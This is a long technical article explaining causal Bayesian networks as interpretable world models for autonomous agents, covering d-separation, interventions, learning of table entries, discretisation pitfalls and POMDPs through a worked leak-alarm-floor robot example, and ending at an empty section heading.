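# Causal Bayesian Networks as Interpretable World Models for Autonomous Agents

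## World models, Bayesian networks and what makes a network causal

A causal Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Each node stands for a variable, such as whether a pipe is leaking. Each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects, and each node has a table giving the probability of its values for every combination of its direct causes' values. One can use the diagram and tables to calculate what an observation makes likely and what an action would cause. An autonomous agent, meaning a robot or program that acts without step-by-step instructions, can use such a network to predict the likely results of an action before taking it. The network also appeals to designers, who can read the same diagram, dispute an arrow and correct a probability.

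### Agents and their world models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, describe agents as adaptive, goal-directed systems, which choose actions to achieve some outcome and would choose differently if they knew that the consequences of their actions had changed. Their example is a firm that sets prices to maximise profit and reprices when supply or demand shifts. An agent needs some way to predict the consequences of its actions, and whatever it uses to do this is its world model. Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* traces the idea to a 1943 book by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that organisms carry a small model of reality in their heads and try out hypotheses on it before they act.

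In AI the term has a fairly stable core and very loose edges. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, credit an early version to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a control system a second module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. They write the general form as a probability distribution

$$p(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t),$$

which takes the present state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ and gives probabilities for the next state, the next observation and the reward. Almost everything that matters for interpretability hides in the letter $s$. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, complain that people apply the one label to predictors of the next observation, to compressed summaries of observations and to models of causal mechanisms, which are quite different things to have built.

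In Dreamer, a family of agents from Google DeepMind, a neural network learns the state. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the third version, in which an encoder turns each camera image into a code. A recurrent network keeps a summary of what has happened so far and updates it using the previous code and the last action. Another network predicts the next code from that summary alone. Other networks use the summary and the code to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Training adjusts all these networks together to improve the reconstructions and predictions. A separate pair of networks then learns how to behave from sequences of predicted codes, without using the images. With the same settings throughout, the method outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks.

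The codes in this version are discrete, but they are hard to read as a list of facts because training, rather than a person, determines what each category stands for, and a single category may track parts of different facts. A person can decode the predictions into pictures. For example, given five images of a maze and a list of actions, the model produced 45 further frames. These pictures show what the model predicts but not why it predicts it.

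The newest version, Dreamer 4, switches to continuous codes. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that it learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded play alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *CausalDreamer* (2026) starts from a Dreamer 4 model with 350 million parameters and changes only the code that the model predicts. Dreamer 4 also contains a "causal tokenizer", but "causal" here means that the component processes each video frame without using later ones, not that it uses a graph of causes.

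Kori and Russo observe that Dreamer's learned states need not have any explicit causal or semantic interpretation, and *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a review, lists the difficulty of interpreting such states among the limitations of this whole family of models. The states can still contain information that a decoder can recover. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) describes a robot navigation model whose finished codes were used to train decoders, which recovered free space, surface depth and the layout of objects 0.4 seconds into the future. The decoders did better with the predicted code than with the pooled features that any of four standard image encoders extracted from the real future frame. However, someone had to choose these quantities beforehand and train a decoder for them, and a decoder of this sort does not show which quantities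 the model uses to predict which others.

The designers of an explicit world model name its variables first, and the dependencies between those variables make up the model. According to Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, a Bayesian network is a model of the environment, whereas rule-based systems and neural networks are models of a reasoning process.

### Variables, arrows and tables

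A Bayesian network has two parts. The first is a directed acyclic graph, in which the nodes are variables joined by arrows and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it. The second part is a probability table for each variable, with one row for each combination of its parents' values. The table for a variable without parents has a single row.

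The two parts together fix the joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every complete combination of values. To get the probability of a combination, one takes the matching entry from each table and multiplies:

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the parents of variable $i$. The formula is less restrictive than it looks. By the ordinary rules of probability one can always write a joint distribution as such a product, provided that each variable depends on all those before it in some ordering. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) makes the point that a network earns its keep through the arrows it leaves out: each missing arrow is a dependence that the modeller has dropped because some conditional independence permits it.

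Suppose a robot looks after a building. Its world model has three yes-or-no variables: a water leak (L), a leak alarm (A) and damage to the floor (F). The leak causes the other two, so the graph is A ← L → F, with the tables below.

| Variable | Value of its parent | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Leak (L) | no parent | 0.1 |
| Alarm (A) | leak | 0.9 |
| Alarm (A) | no leak | 0.05 |
| Floor damage (F) | leak | 0.8 |
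| Floor damage (F) | no leak | 0.02 |

The probability that a leak, an alarm and damage all occur is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072. The probability that none of them occurs is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.838.

Now the alarm rings, and the robot has to judge the state of a floor that it cannot see. An alarm together with a leak has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A false alarm has probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Alarms of either kind therefore have probability 0.135, and the share of them that come with a leak is

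$$P(L\mid A)=\frac{0.09}{0.135}\approx 0.667.$$

One alarm in three is false, even though the sensor is fairly good, because leaks are rare to begin with. The floor then follows from the two rows of its own table, weighted by how likely each row now is:

$$P(F\mid A)=0.667\times 0.8+0.333\times 0.02\approx 0.54.$$

If the alarm is silent, the probability of a leak drops to about 0.012 and P(F | no A) to about 0.029. If the alarm's state is unknown, P(F) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.098. The alarm is thus a strong sign of floor damage, even though no arrow connects the two.

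A designer could have written down the eight joint probabilities directly, but few people could supply them with any confidence. Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, argued that people judge probabilities quickly and reliably when only a few related propositions are involved, such as how often a given disease leads to a given complication, but struggle with conjunctions of many propositions. He added that people who are reluctant to give a number can usually still say readily whether two things are related once a third is known. A designer can fill in the network's tables by judging small groups of variables, and draw its graph by judging only which variables are relevant to which.

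### Reading independence off the graph

That last kind of judgement has an exact counterpart in the graph. Pearl's standard example contains every pattern needed. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery.

Rain, wetness and slipperiness form a chain, rain → wet → slippery. Learning that it rained raises the probability that the pavement is slippery, unless the pavement is already known to be wet. Season, rain and the sprinkler form a fork, rain ← season → sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler vary together because the season affects both, and knowing the season removes that dependence. The leak example is also a fork. If the robot knows that the pipe is leaking, the probability of floor damage is 0.8 whether or not the alarm rings.

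A collider is a pattern in which two arrows meet head to head, as in rain → wet ← sprinkler, and it behaves the opposite way. In a given season, rain and the sprinkler are unrelated, but they become related once we know the pavement is wet. Learning that the sprinkler was on then makes rain less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. Statisticians call this explaining away. Knowing that the pavement is slippery has a similar effect, since slipperiness is evidence of wetness.

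The general rule is called d-separation. A path is any run of connected arrows, whichever way each of them points. A set of variables Z blocks a path in either of two cases:

- the path contains a chain i → j → k or a fork i ← j → k, and the middle variable j is in Z;
- the path contains a collider i → j ← k, and neither j nor any descendant of j (a variable that one can reach from j along the arrows) is in Z.

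If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in any distribution that factorises according to the graph. For example, two paths connect rain and the sprinkler. Knowing the season blocks the path that forks there, and the collider at "wet" blocks the other as long as nothing is known about the state of the pavement.

Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, a 1988 workshop paper, proved that d-separation never yields a false independence. Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, from the same workshop, showed that no other criterion could extract more valid independences from the graph. For every graph, some distribution has exactly the independences that d-separation finds. Two variables that the graph leaves connected may still be independent because of the numbers in the tables. If both rows of the alarm's table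 were 0.05, for example, the alarm would not depend on the leak, despite the arrow between them. If the network is right, a reader can therefore trust a missing arrow, but has to check the table to learn whether an arrow that is present reflects an actual dependence.

### What makes a network causal

Nothing so far requires the arrows to represent causation. In the leak example, the arrow from leak to alarm can be reversed, so that the graph reads A → L → F. Suppose the alarm has a probability of 0.135, the leak has a probability of 0.667 given an alarm and 0.012 without one, and the floor's table is unchanged. The product of these tables then gives the same eight joint probabilities as before, up to rounding, so every observational calculation gives the same result. But if the arrows are read as causal, the reversed network wrongly implies that pressing the alarm's test button makes a leak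 likely.

*A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (2013, originally a 1995 conference paper) stresses this distinction. An "acausal" network represents only conditional independences. Predicting the effects of interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside, requires a causal interpretation.

The extra content is a claim about mechanisms. In a causal Bayesian network, each table describes how one variable gets its value from its direct causes, and that process stays the same when someone intervenes on a different variable. A local change in the world therefore requires only a local change in the model. Suppose a technician fits a better sensor, which cuts the false alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.01. In the network A ← L → F, only one entry changes. In the reversed network, the probability of an alarm falls to 0.099, the probability of a leak after an alarm rises to 0.909,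 and the probability of a leak without an alarm changes slightly. Two tables must be updated, including the one for leaks, even though the pipes have not changed.

Pearl's 2014 chapter states the claim in terms of functions. Each variable is a function of its parents and a random disturbance, $X_i=f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i,\varepsilon_i)$. For the alarm, the disturbance would include flat batteries, corroded contacts and anything else that makes it fail or misfire. The disturbances are independent of one another, and each function stays constant unless something specifically alters it. Deleting the arrows at the sprinkler's node represents a disabled sprinkler, and deleting the arrow from rain to wet represents a tent over the pavement. Pearl regards this ease of revision as the most distinctive feature of Bayesian networks, because it lets an agent handle a new situation immediately, without retraining.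 This works only to the extent that the mechanisms are separable, which is an assumption about the building and its pipes that correct calculation cannot establish.

Richens and Everitt formally define a Bayesian network as causal if one can compute the result of every intervention by dropping the intervened variables' factors from the product.

Kori and Russo, following Pearl, arrange the questions a world model may be needed to answer as a ladder with three levels. Observational questions are about seeing, such as how likely floor damage is when the alarm is ringing. Interventional questions are about doing, such as how likely floor damage is if the robot switches the alarm off. Counterfactual questions are about imagining, such as whether a floor ruined after last night's pipe leak would have been ruined if the pipe had held. Any Bayesian network can be used to answer observational questions.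 Interventional questions require causal arrows, and counterfactual questions generally also require the functions $f_i$, which the tables alone do not determine.

### Where the idea came from

People have drawn causes as arrows since at least 1921, when the geneticist Sewall Wright published his path analysis, which later spread through economics, sociology and psychology. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made such diagrams a tool for computation. In 1982 he published a method for tree-shaped networks in which each node exchanges messages with its neighbours until all the probabilities agree with the evidence. He wanted to model how readers combine their expectations about meaning with evidence from the page to reach one coherent interpretation. Bayesian networks later became popular in expert systems, programs meant to reproduce the judgement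 of a specialist such as a doctor. Pearl told Edge, an online magazine, that the idea was to model the domain instead of the procedures applied to it. Users would enter local pieces of knowledge about a disease and its symptoms, and the machine would combine them as evidence came in.

Pearl's 1985 paper already described the arrows as direct causal influences, but its calculations dealt with how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. A theory of intervention came in the 1990s. Pearl and Thomas Verma set out the account in terms of functions in 1991, and in 1993 the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines published *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, which gave the networks a causal reading and developed methods for finding causal structure in data.

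Psychologists then adopted the formalism as a theory of human learning. In *A Theory of Causal Learning in Children* (2004), Alison Gopnik and colleagues, including Glymour, proposed that young children build causal maps of their surroundings, and that causal Bayesian networks describe both the maps and how children revise them after watching events or trying things out. The proposal concerns which conclusions children draw from which evidence, and does not require a child's brain to contain anything like a probability table.

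## Why the variables are discrete and what the tables cost

The leak, the alarm and the floor damage in the robot's model each have two possible values. A causal network can also contain continuous quantities, such as water pressure, but then the designer has to supply a formula that links each quantity to its causes. Discrete variables can use a table instead, and its entries can be learned essentially by counting. The drawbacks are that tables can grow very fast and that someone has to choose the cutoffs for any quantity without natural divisions.

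### Learning a row by counting

A formula limits the form a relationship can take. If a designer models floor damage as a linear function of water depth and soaking time, an extra hour of soaking adds the same damage at every depth. A table lets the effect of one cause depend on the others in any way. Each row can also be read as a sentence, such as "when there is a leak, the alarm rings nine times in ten", so a plumber can dispute it without knowing anything about Bayesian networks.

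Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, explains the counting with a tossed thumbtack, which lands on its point or its head with some unknown probability. The learner starts with a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over the possible values of that probability. Its two parameters, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_0$, work like counts of imaginary past cases. After $n_1$ real cases of "yes" and $n_0$ of "no", the learner simply adds the real counts to the imaginary ones, and the probability that the next case is a "yes" becomes

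$$\frac{\alpha_1+n_1}{\alpha_1+\alpha_0+n_1+n_0}.$$

Setting both parameters to 1 gives a uniform prior, under which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. If the robot has recorded 20 leaks and the alarm rang in 18 of them, the estimate for the alarm's "leak" row is 19/22, or 0.864. If it has recorded only two leaks and the alarm rang both times, the estimate is 3/4. With the plain fraction, the estimate would be 1, and the robot would take a silent alarm as proof that there is no leak.

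| Leaks recorded | Alarms among them | Estimate | Central 95% of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.025 to 0.975 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.864 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| 200 | 180 | 0.896 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

If the agent keeps the counts beside the probabilities, a designer can tell how much evidence supports each row. This matters most for rows with no data. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, notes that as a variable gains parents, some combinations of their values may never appear in the data, which leaves the ratio of counts undefined. The textbook's remedy is a prior, but a prior also fills the empty row with 0.5, which looks like an estimate from data unless the count is shown.

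The starting counts can encode a designer's knowledge. Heckerman suggests stating a probability along with the number of observed cases that one's experience is equivalent to. A designer who trusts the 0.9 in the alarm's table about as much as an estimate from ten observed leaks starts with counts of 9 and 1. If the alarm then sounds during both of the next two leaks, the estimate rises only to 11/12, or 0.917. A Dirichlet distribution extends this method to variables with more than two values, using one count per value.

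This method updates each row separately, assuming, sometimes wrongly, that one row carries no information about another. An oversensitive batch of sensors, for instance, would trigger the alarm more often both with a leak and without one. The method also needs complete records. If the alarm rings and nobody checks the pipe, it is unclear which row to update. The expectation–maximisation algorithm splits such a case between the rows. Under the current tables, the probability of a leak given an alarm is 0.667, so the algorithm adds 0.667 of an alarm to the "leak" row and 0.333 to the "no leak" row. It then re-estimates the tables and splits the case again, repeating these steps until the estimates converge. They may converge to a local optimum rather than the best solution overall.

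### How tables grow and how to shorten them

The table for a yes-or-no variable with $k$ yes-or-no parents has $2^k$ rows. Three parents give 8 rows and ten give 1,024. Ten parents with four values each give more than a million. Data run short well before the table gets that large. With 1,024 rows, an even spread of 10,000 records would leave fewer than ten for each, and real records cluster in the common combinations, which leaves even fewer for the rest.

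The whole network stays small if every variable has few parents. Thirty binary variables with at most three parents each need at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers. The full joint distribution over the same variables needs $2^{30}-1$, which is over a billion.

When a variable really does have many causes, the designer can still shorten its table by assuming something about how they combine. The noisy-OR makes two assumptions, which *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013) sets out: each cause has some probability of producing the effect on its own, and that probability stays the same whatever other causes are present. The effect then fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

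$$P(\text{effect})=1-(1-p_0)\prod_{i\ \text{present}}(1-p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the parameter for cause $i$, and $p_0$ is a base rate for everything the designer left out. A variable with ten parents therefore requires 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

Suppose that rain through an open window can also ruin the robot's floor, with probability 0.5. The existing table gives the floor a 0.2 probability of surviving a leak, base rate included. If both happen, the floor survives with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the probability of damage is 0.9. This calculation requires no observations of a leak and rain together, which makes it attractive but also risky. The figure is wrong if a pump starts whenever rain comes in and also drains the water from the leak.

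The noisy-OR extends to variables with several levels. In one case from *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013), the complete table had 54 free parameters and the extended noisy-OR had 10. *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference* treats the noisy-OR as one of a family of models in which causes contribute independently to an effect. Other models in the family combine the contributions by adding them up, taking the largest or requiring all of them.

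A table can also be shortened when many of its rows are identical. *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 2013) studies independences that hold only when certain variables have certain values. Suppose ten binary variables affect an alarm, and one of them is whether the power is on. Without power the alarm stays silent whatever the other nine values are, so 512 of the table's 1,024 rows are the same. The paper proposes storing such a table as a tree. If the tree branches on power first, a single leaf replaces all 512 rows and can still be read as a sentence.

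In that context, the arrows from the other nine causes to the alarm can be ignored. An example in *Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) shows that this can create further independences elsewhere in the network that are not visible from the graph alone. The tree assumes less than the noisy-OR, since it only requires some rows to be equal. *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond* (2015) gives an example of a regularity that such a tree cannot express, a "partial independence", which is an equality between table entries. *A New Perspective on Learning Context-Specific Independence* (2020) describes more flexible forms, including lists of rules and decision graphs, which merge equivalent branches.

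### The cost of calculating an answer

Inference can be slow even when the tables are short. Heckerman reports that both exact and approximate inference in arbitrary discrete networks are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. He traces the difficulty to undirected cycles, which are loops that appear when one ignores the direction of the arrows.

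Treewidth measures the difficulty more exactly. To find the probability of one variable, an algorithm can eliminate the others one at a time. For each one, it multiplies the tables that include that variable and sums over the variable's values. The result is a new table over the other variables in those tables. Some orders of elimination produce much larger tables than others. The treewidth is the number of variables in the largest new table under the order that keeps that table smallest. For binary variables, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables but doubles with each extra unit of treewidth.

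The leak network has a treewidth of 1. A thousand four-variable loops joined in a chain contain a thousand undirected cycles but have a treewidth of only 2, so even many cycles do little harm when they are connected this simply. Suppose instead that the robot models damp on a floor as a 40-by-40 grid of tiles, where each tile depends on the tile to its left and the one above. No table has more than four rows, and the whole model fits in 6,400 numbers. But the treewidth is at least 40, so to calculate the probability for the last tile by elimination, the robot would have to build a table with more than a trillion entries.

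A variable with many parents makes inference hard for the same reason, because its table already joins all of them. *A New Look at Causal Independence* (2013) notes that inference remains intractable even with a noisy-OR if the software expands the few parameters back into the full table. *Parameter Adjustment in Bayes Networks. The generalized noisy OR-gate* (2013) describes an algorithm that works with the parameters directly, and its running time at a node grows only in proportion to the number of causes.

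These are worst cases. Heckerman considers many practical networks simple enough for efficient inference, or possible to simplify without losing much accuracy. Still, a designer who adds an arrow needs more data and more computing time, and the extra time depends on where in the graph the arrow goes.

### How binning can create a false arrow

Leaks and alarms are yes-or-no variables, but water depth is continuous. Discretising a continuous variable, which means dividing it into a finite number of values, can make one variable appear to affect another directly when it does not.

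In a small example, X is which of two valves is open, Z is the water depth under a floorboard, from 1 to 4, and Y is whether the board warps. The true graph is X → Z → Y, so once the depth is known, knowing which valve is open doesn't help predict warping. When X = 0 the depth is 1 or 3, and when X = 1 it is 2 or 4. The probability of warping is 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 at depths 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively.

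Now the designer records depth only as low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). If the depth is low and X = 0, the depth must be 1, and the probability of warping is 0.1. If it is low and X = 1, the depth must be 2, and the probability is 0.3. For high depths, the two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.9. The valve still predicts warping given the recorded depth, so it is reasonable for an algorithm that searches for independences to add the arrow X → Y. This dependence among the recorded variables is real, but a reader who takes the arrow for a mechanism will look for a way the valve warps boards without water.

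Sun, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, proved that this happens quite generally with Gaussian variables, whose values follow bell curves. If three such variables are all related to one another, and the first and third are independent given the second, then replacing the second with a binned version destroys that independence, however many bins there are. The theorem doesn't give the size of the leftover dependence, which can be tiny when the bins are narrow, but a large enough sample will reveal it. In their simulations, with 2 to 12 bins and up to 2,000 samples, standard tests reported false dependences far more often than the intended 5%, and the error rate rose with the sample size.

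The proposed test tries to recover the relationship between the underlying continuous quantities, assuming that each binned variable comes from a Gaussian one. It splits each variable at its mean, counts how often two variables are both above their means, and works back to the correlation that would produce that count. It then uses all the correlations to check whether two variables are still related when the others are held fixed. The false-positive rate stayed near 5%, but the test needed about 1,000 samples to detect real dependences reliably, particularly when at least one of the two tested variables was continuous.

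Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, improved on the earlier test by using more of the data. Two variables with three bins each form a grid of nine cells, and the share of cases in each cell gives an equation for the same correlation. The earlier test used one of these equations. The new test combines all nine, and it detected real dependences more often, especially in small samples. When the researchers used the tests to learn whole graphs, standard tests did worse as the data grew, because larger samples strengthened the statistical support for the same wrong answers.

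The Gaussian assumption limits both tests, and the valve example does not satisfy it. In *Permutation-Based Rank Test in the Presence of Discretization*, Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025) instead shuffle the data repeatedly to estimate which values a test statistic tends to take when there is no real relationship. They report that this controls false positives even when some or all of the variables are binned.

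Binning can also cause the learned graph to miss arrows. According to the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026), binning can make the tests more stable in very small samples but often weakens faint, nonlinear dependences. The number and placement of the bins affect both the tables and the graph, and the simplest schemes, such as equal-width bins, ignore how the variables depend on one another. Some methods choose the bins while learning the graph, to preserve the dependences that matter.

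Finer bins would solve the valve problem, since the false arrow disappears when Z has four values. But they also make the tables large again. Three parents with two bins each give 8 rows, and with eight bins each they give 512. A designer therefore has to balance the risk of false arrows against the risk of empty rows, and cannot judge that balance from the finished network. The raw measurements, or at least a record of how they were binned, have to remain available.

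### Networks that run through time

The leak network describes a single moment, and its graph cannot contain a loop. Buildings do have loops, such as when damp corrodes a pipe, which then leaks and causes more damp. A dynamic Bayesian network handles this by giving each variable a separate copy for every time step. Damp today can cause corrosion tomorrow and a leak the day after, and since those arrows run forward in time, they don't form a cycle. The network normally uses the same tables at every step, so a longer history needs no more parameters.

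A partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds an agent. One table gives the probability of the next state for each present state and action. A second table gives the probability of each observation in each state, because the agent cannot see the state directly. A reward function scores the outcomes. The agent keeps a belief, a probability for every possible state, and updates it after each action and observation.

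Suppose the robot has just heard the alarm and believes with probability 0.667 that there is a leak. It waits an hour. Existing leaks do not stop by themselves, and a new one starts with probability 0.01 per hour, so the belief rises to 0.67. If the robot checks the alarm again and it is silent, the belief falls to

$$\frac{0.67\times 0.1}{0.67\times 0.1+0.33\times 0.95}\approx 0.18.$$

If the alarm is ringing, the belief rises to about 0.97. Both figures assume that the sensor's errors are independent from hour to hour. A flat battery would break that assumption, and the designer would have to add the battery to the state.

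Modeling change over time also makes inference harder. Variables that start out independent become dependent through their shared past, so exact inference in even a sparse dynamic network can eventually require a probability for every combination of present values. With 30 binary variables, that again means about a billion numbers, although the tables hold only a few hundred. Large systems usually use approximate inference instead.

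POMDPs of this kind are the usual world models in discrete active inference, a framework associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston in which agents choose actions both for their value and for the information they provide. *Active Inference* (2026) identifies the agent's world model with its transition and observation tables, and describes how the agent sorts inputs, which may be continuous, into categories before reasoning with them. It adds that having a model is what matters for this kind of agent, whether or not the model is correct. A designer who wants to rely on the tables also needs them to be correct, and the valve example shows how much can depend on where the category boundaries lie.

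### Da Costa's class of networks

An agent that learns its own network must search an enormous number of possible graphs. In *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*, Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues (2025) put the number of possible graph shapes for ten variables at over a trillion, not counting the different ways to assign the variables to positions in each shape. One way to narrow the search is to consider only networks built from a few standard parts.

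Da Costa (2024), in *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents*, proposes such a class for agents that gradually come to understand wide-ranging, complex worlds. He sets four requirements:

1. The class must be expressive enough to approximate the relevant interactions between an agent and its environment.
2. It must be coarse enough for the agent to search.
3. Each network must be interpretable, so that people can understand what the agent believes and why it acts as it does.
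4. Each network must support fast action, perception and learning.

The first two conflict, as Da Costa acknowledges, because a class that can describe more worlds usually contains more networks to search.

For discrete states, the basic part is a POMDP, which the agent can extend in four ways. The POMDP can run over more time steps. It can have several factors that change side by side, such as an object's position and its colour. It can include extra states that act as velocity or acceleration, so that the recent past affects what happens next. A second POMDP can also sit above the first and describe slower or more abstract changes. For continuous states, Da Costa suggests a set of simple linear equations with a discrete variable that switches between them. For instance, a ball on a pool table follows one equation away from the walls and another at each wall.

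The case for interpretability is that these networks are sparse, meaning they have few arrows, and that the arrows represent causes. The paper does not test whether reading such a network helps people understand the agent or predict its behaviour better. Sparsity plausibly helps, since a few arrows are easier to follow than many, but it does less to explain what the nodes mean. The agent has to infer both the graph and its parameters from data, and the states are hidden, so a reader might see that state 3 leads to state 7 without knowing what either stands for. Dreamer's learned codes present much the same difficulty.

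In the 2025 follow-up, Da Costa and colleagues keep the overall design but narrow the search by largely fixing the architecture in advance. The learner chooses only how far to extend it in each of the four ways. They describe discrete models as extremely expressive but say they scale poorly to data with many dimensions. Their strongest evidence on performance comes from an agent that plans from pixels in Atari-style games. They report that it was competitive with DreamerV3, learned faster early on and used far fewer parameters. But that agent used the switching linear equations, so its success is little evidence of how far probability tables can scale. In the robotics and behavioural studies they review, people had written the model structure by hand.

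Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) see learning structure and parameters together at scale as the main unsolved problem. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, they describe an agent that holds several hypotheses about the structure of its world and chooses actions to get the observations that would best distinguish them. It can compare the hypotheses quickly because it reuses its existing beliefs about parameters instead of learning each candidate from scratch. They demonstrate this on a small puzzle with three balls, in which the agent starts with a plausible set of hypotheses.

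## What the network can and cannot say about interventions

The leak network gives the robot the probability of floor damage given that the alarm is silent. To decide whether to switch the alarm off, the robot instead needs the probability of damage if it silences the alarm itself. The robot can compute both from the same tables, and the two calculations differ by a single factor.

### Seeing a silent alarm and silencing it

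The joint distribution of a Bayesian network is a product with one entry from each table. Suppose someone sets a variable X to the value x from outside. X's usual causes no longer decide its value, so its old table no longer applies. In the new table, every row gives x a probability of 1 and every other value a probability of 0. Nothing has happened to the processes behind the other variables, so their tables stay as they were. The factor for X in the new product is therefore 1 when a combination of values includes x, and 0 otherwise. That amounts to deleting X's table and ruling out every combination that disagrees with x:

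$$P(v\mid do(x))=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\prod_{i:\,V_i\notin X}P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i) & \text{if } v \text{ agrees with } x,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This formula is the truncated factorisation. X can be one variable or several set together.

To predict the effect of silencing the alarm, do(A=0), the robot deletes the alarm's table and keeps the other two. Adding up the cases with and without a leak gives a risk of 0.098, the same as before the intervention. Observing that the alarm was silent gave a risk of 0.029, so a robot that confused this observation with the intervention would disconnect the alarm to protect the floor.

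Observing a silent alarm and silencing it give different probabilities for a leak that damages the floor. The joint probability of a leak, a silent alarm and a damaged floor is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008. Conditioning on silence divides this by the overall probability of silence, 0.865, and gives about 0.009. Intervening divides it instead by 0.1, the probability of a silent alarm during a leak, because that entry no longer applies, and gives 0.08. Alarms are seldom silent during leaks, so an observed silence makes a leak unlikely, but a silence imposed by the robot leaves the probability of a leak unchanged.

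Stopping the leak, do(L=0), deletes the leak's table and sets the floor's probability to the 0.02 in its "no leak" row. Observing that there is no leak gives the same probability, because the leak has no parents in this network, so no common cause can link it to the floor.

| Value | P(F) after seeing it | P(F) after setting it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm silent | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| Alarm ringing | 0.54 | 0.098 |
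| No leak | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Leak | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An intervention also affects other variables only in the direction of the arrows. Observing that the floor is undamaged lowers the probability of a leak from 0.1 to 0.022, but repairing the floor leaves that probability at 0.1.

The intervention do(L=0) describes a night on which no leak happens, so it does not cover a robot that closes the stop valve after the water has run for an hour. Representing that action requires a network with separate nodes for water earlier and later in the night.

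Richens and Everitt point out that without the formula, a modeller would need a separate joint distribution for every possible intervention. Three yes-or-no variables allow 26 ways of setting one or more of them, and thirty allow more than 200 trillion. The network generates all these distributions from one set of tables.

### Changing a table without fixing the value

Most actions change a variable's probabilities without fixing its value. A plumber who insulates the pipes, for example, makes leaks rarer but still possible. A soft intervention represents such an action by replacing the variable's probability table. If insulation cuts the probability of a leak from 0.1 to 0.04, the risk to the floor falls to 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.02, or about 0.051.

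The new table may also have new parents, as long as the extra arrows do not create a cycle. Suppose the designers connect the alarm to a pump, so that a leak damages the floor with probability 0.3 if the alarm rings and still 0.8 if it does not. The floor now has two parents, and its overall risk is 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8) + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.053. Switching the alarm off, which previously had no effect on the floor, now raises the risk to 0.098.

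Richens and Everitt observe that one generally has to know the graph to define an intervention that makes one variable depend on another. For example, the leak can't be made to depend on the alarm while the alarm depends on the leak. Their proofs therefore use a narrower class, local interventions, which apply a fixed function to a variable's value regardless of the values of other variables. The function might set a constant, shift a number by a fixed amount or swap yes and no. If an electrician wires the alarm backwards, for example, every entry p in its table becomes 1 − p, and the probability of a leak when the alarm is silent becomes 0.667.

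They also allow mixtures, in which one of several interventions happens at random:

$$P(v\mid\sigma^*)=\sum_i p_i\,P(v\mid\sigma_i),\qquad \sum_i p_i=1.$$

If decorators switch the alarm off on 30% of days without telling the robot, the overall probability of damage to the floor stays at 0.098. But the probability of damage given a silent alarm rises from 0.029 to 0.052, because silence is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

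All of this rests on modularity, the assumption that intervening on one variable does not change the mechanisms of the others. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) includes this assumption in its definition of an intervention, which replaces the equations of the chosen variables with constants and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Whether an action fits that definition depends on the building. If the robot silences the alarm by cutting a circuit that also powers a drainage pump, the floor's table changes too, and do(A=0) does not correctly describe the action. The designers could add the power supply as a node, or describe the action as a change to both tables. They can also partly test the assumption by silencing the alarm on randomly chosen nights and checking whether leaks and damage occur at their usual rates.

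### Planning when the environment may have shifted

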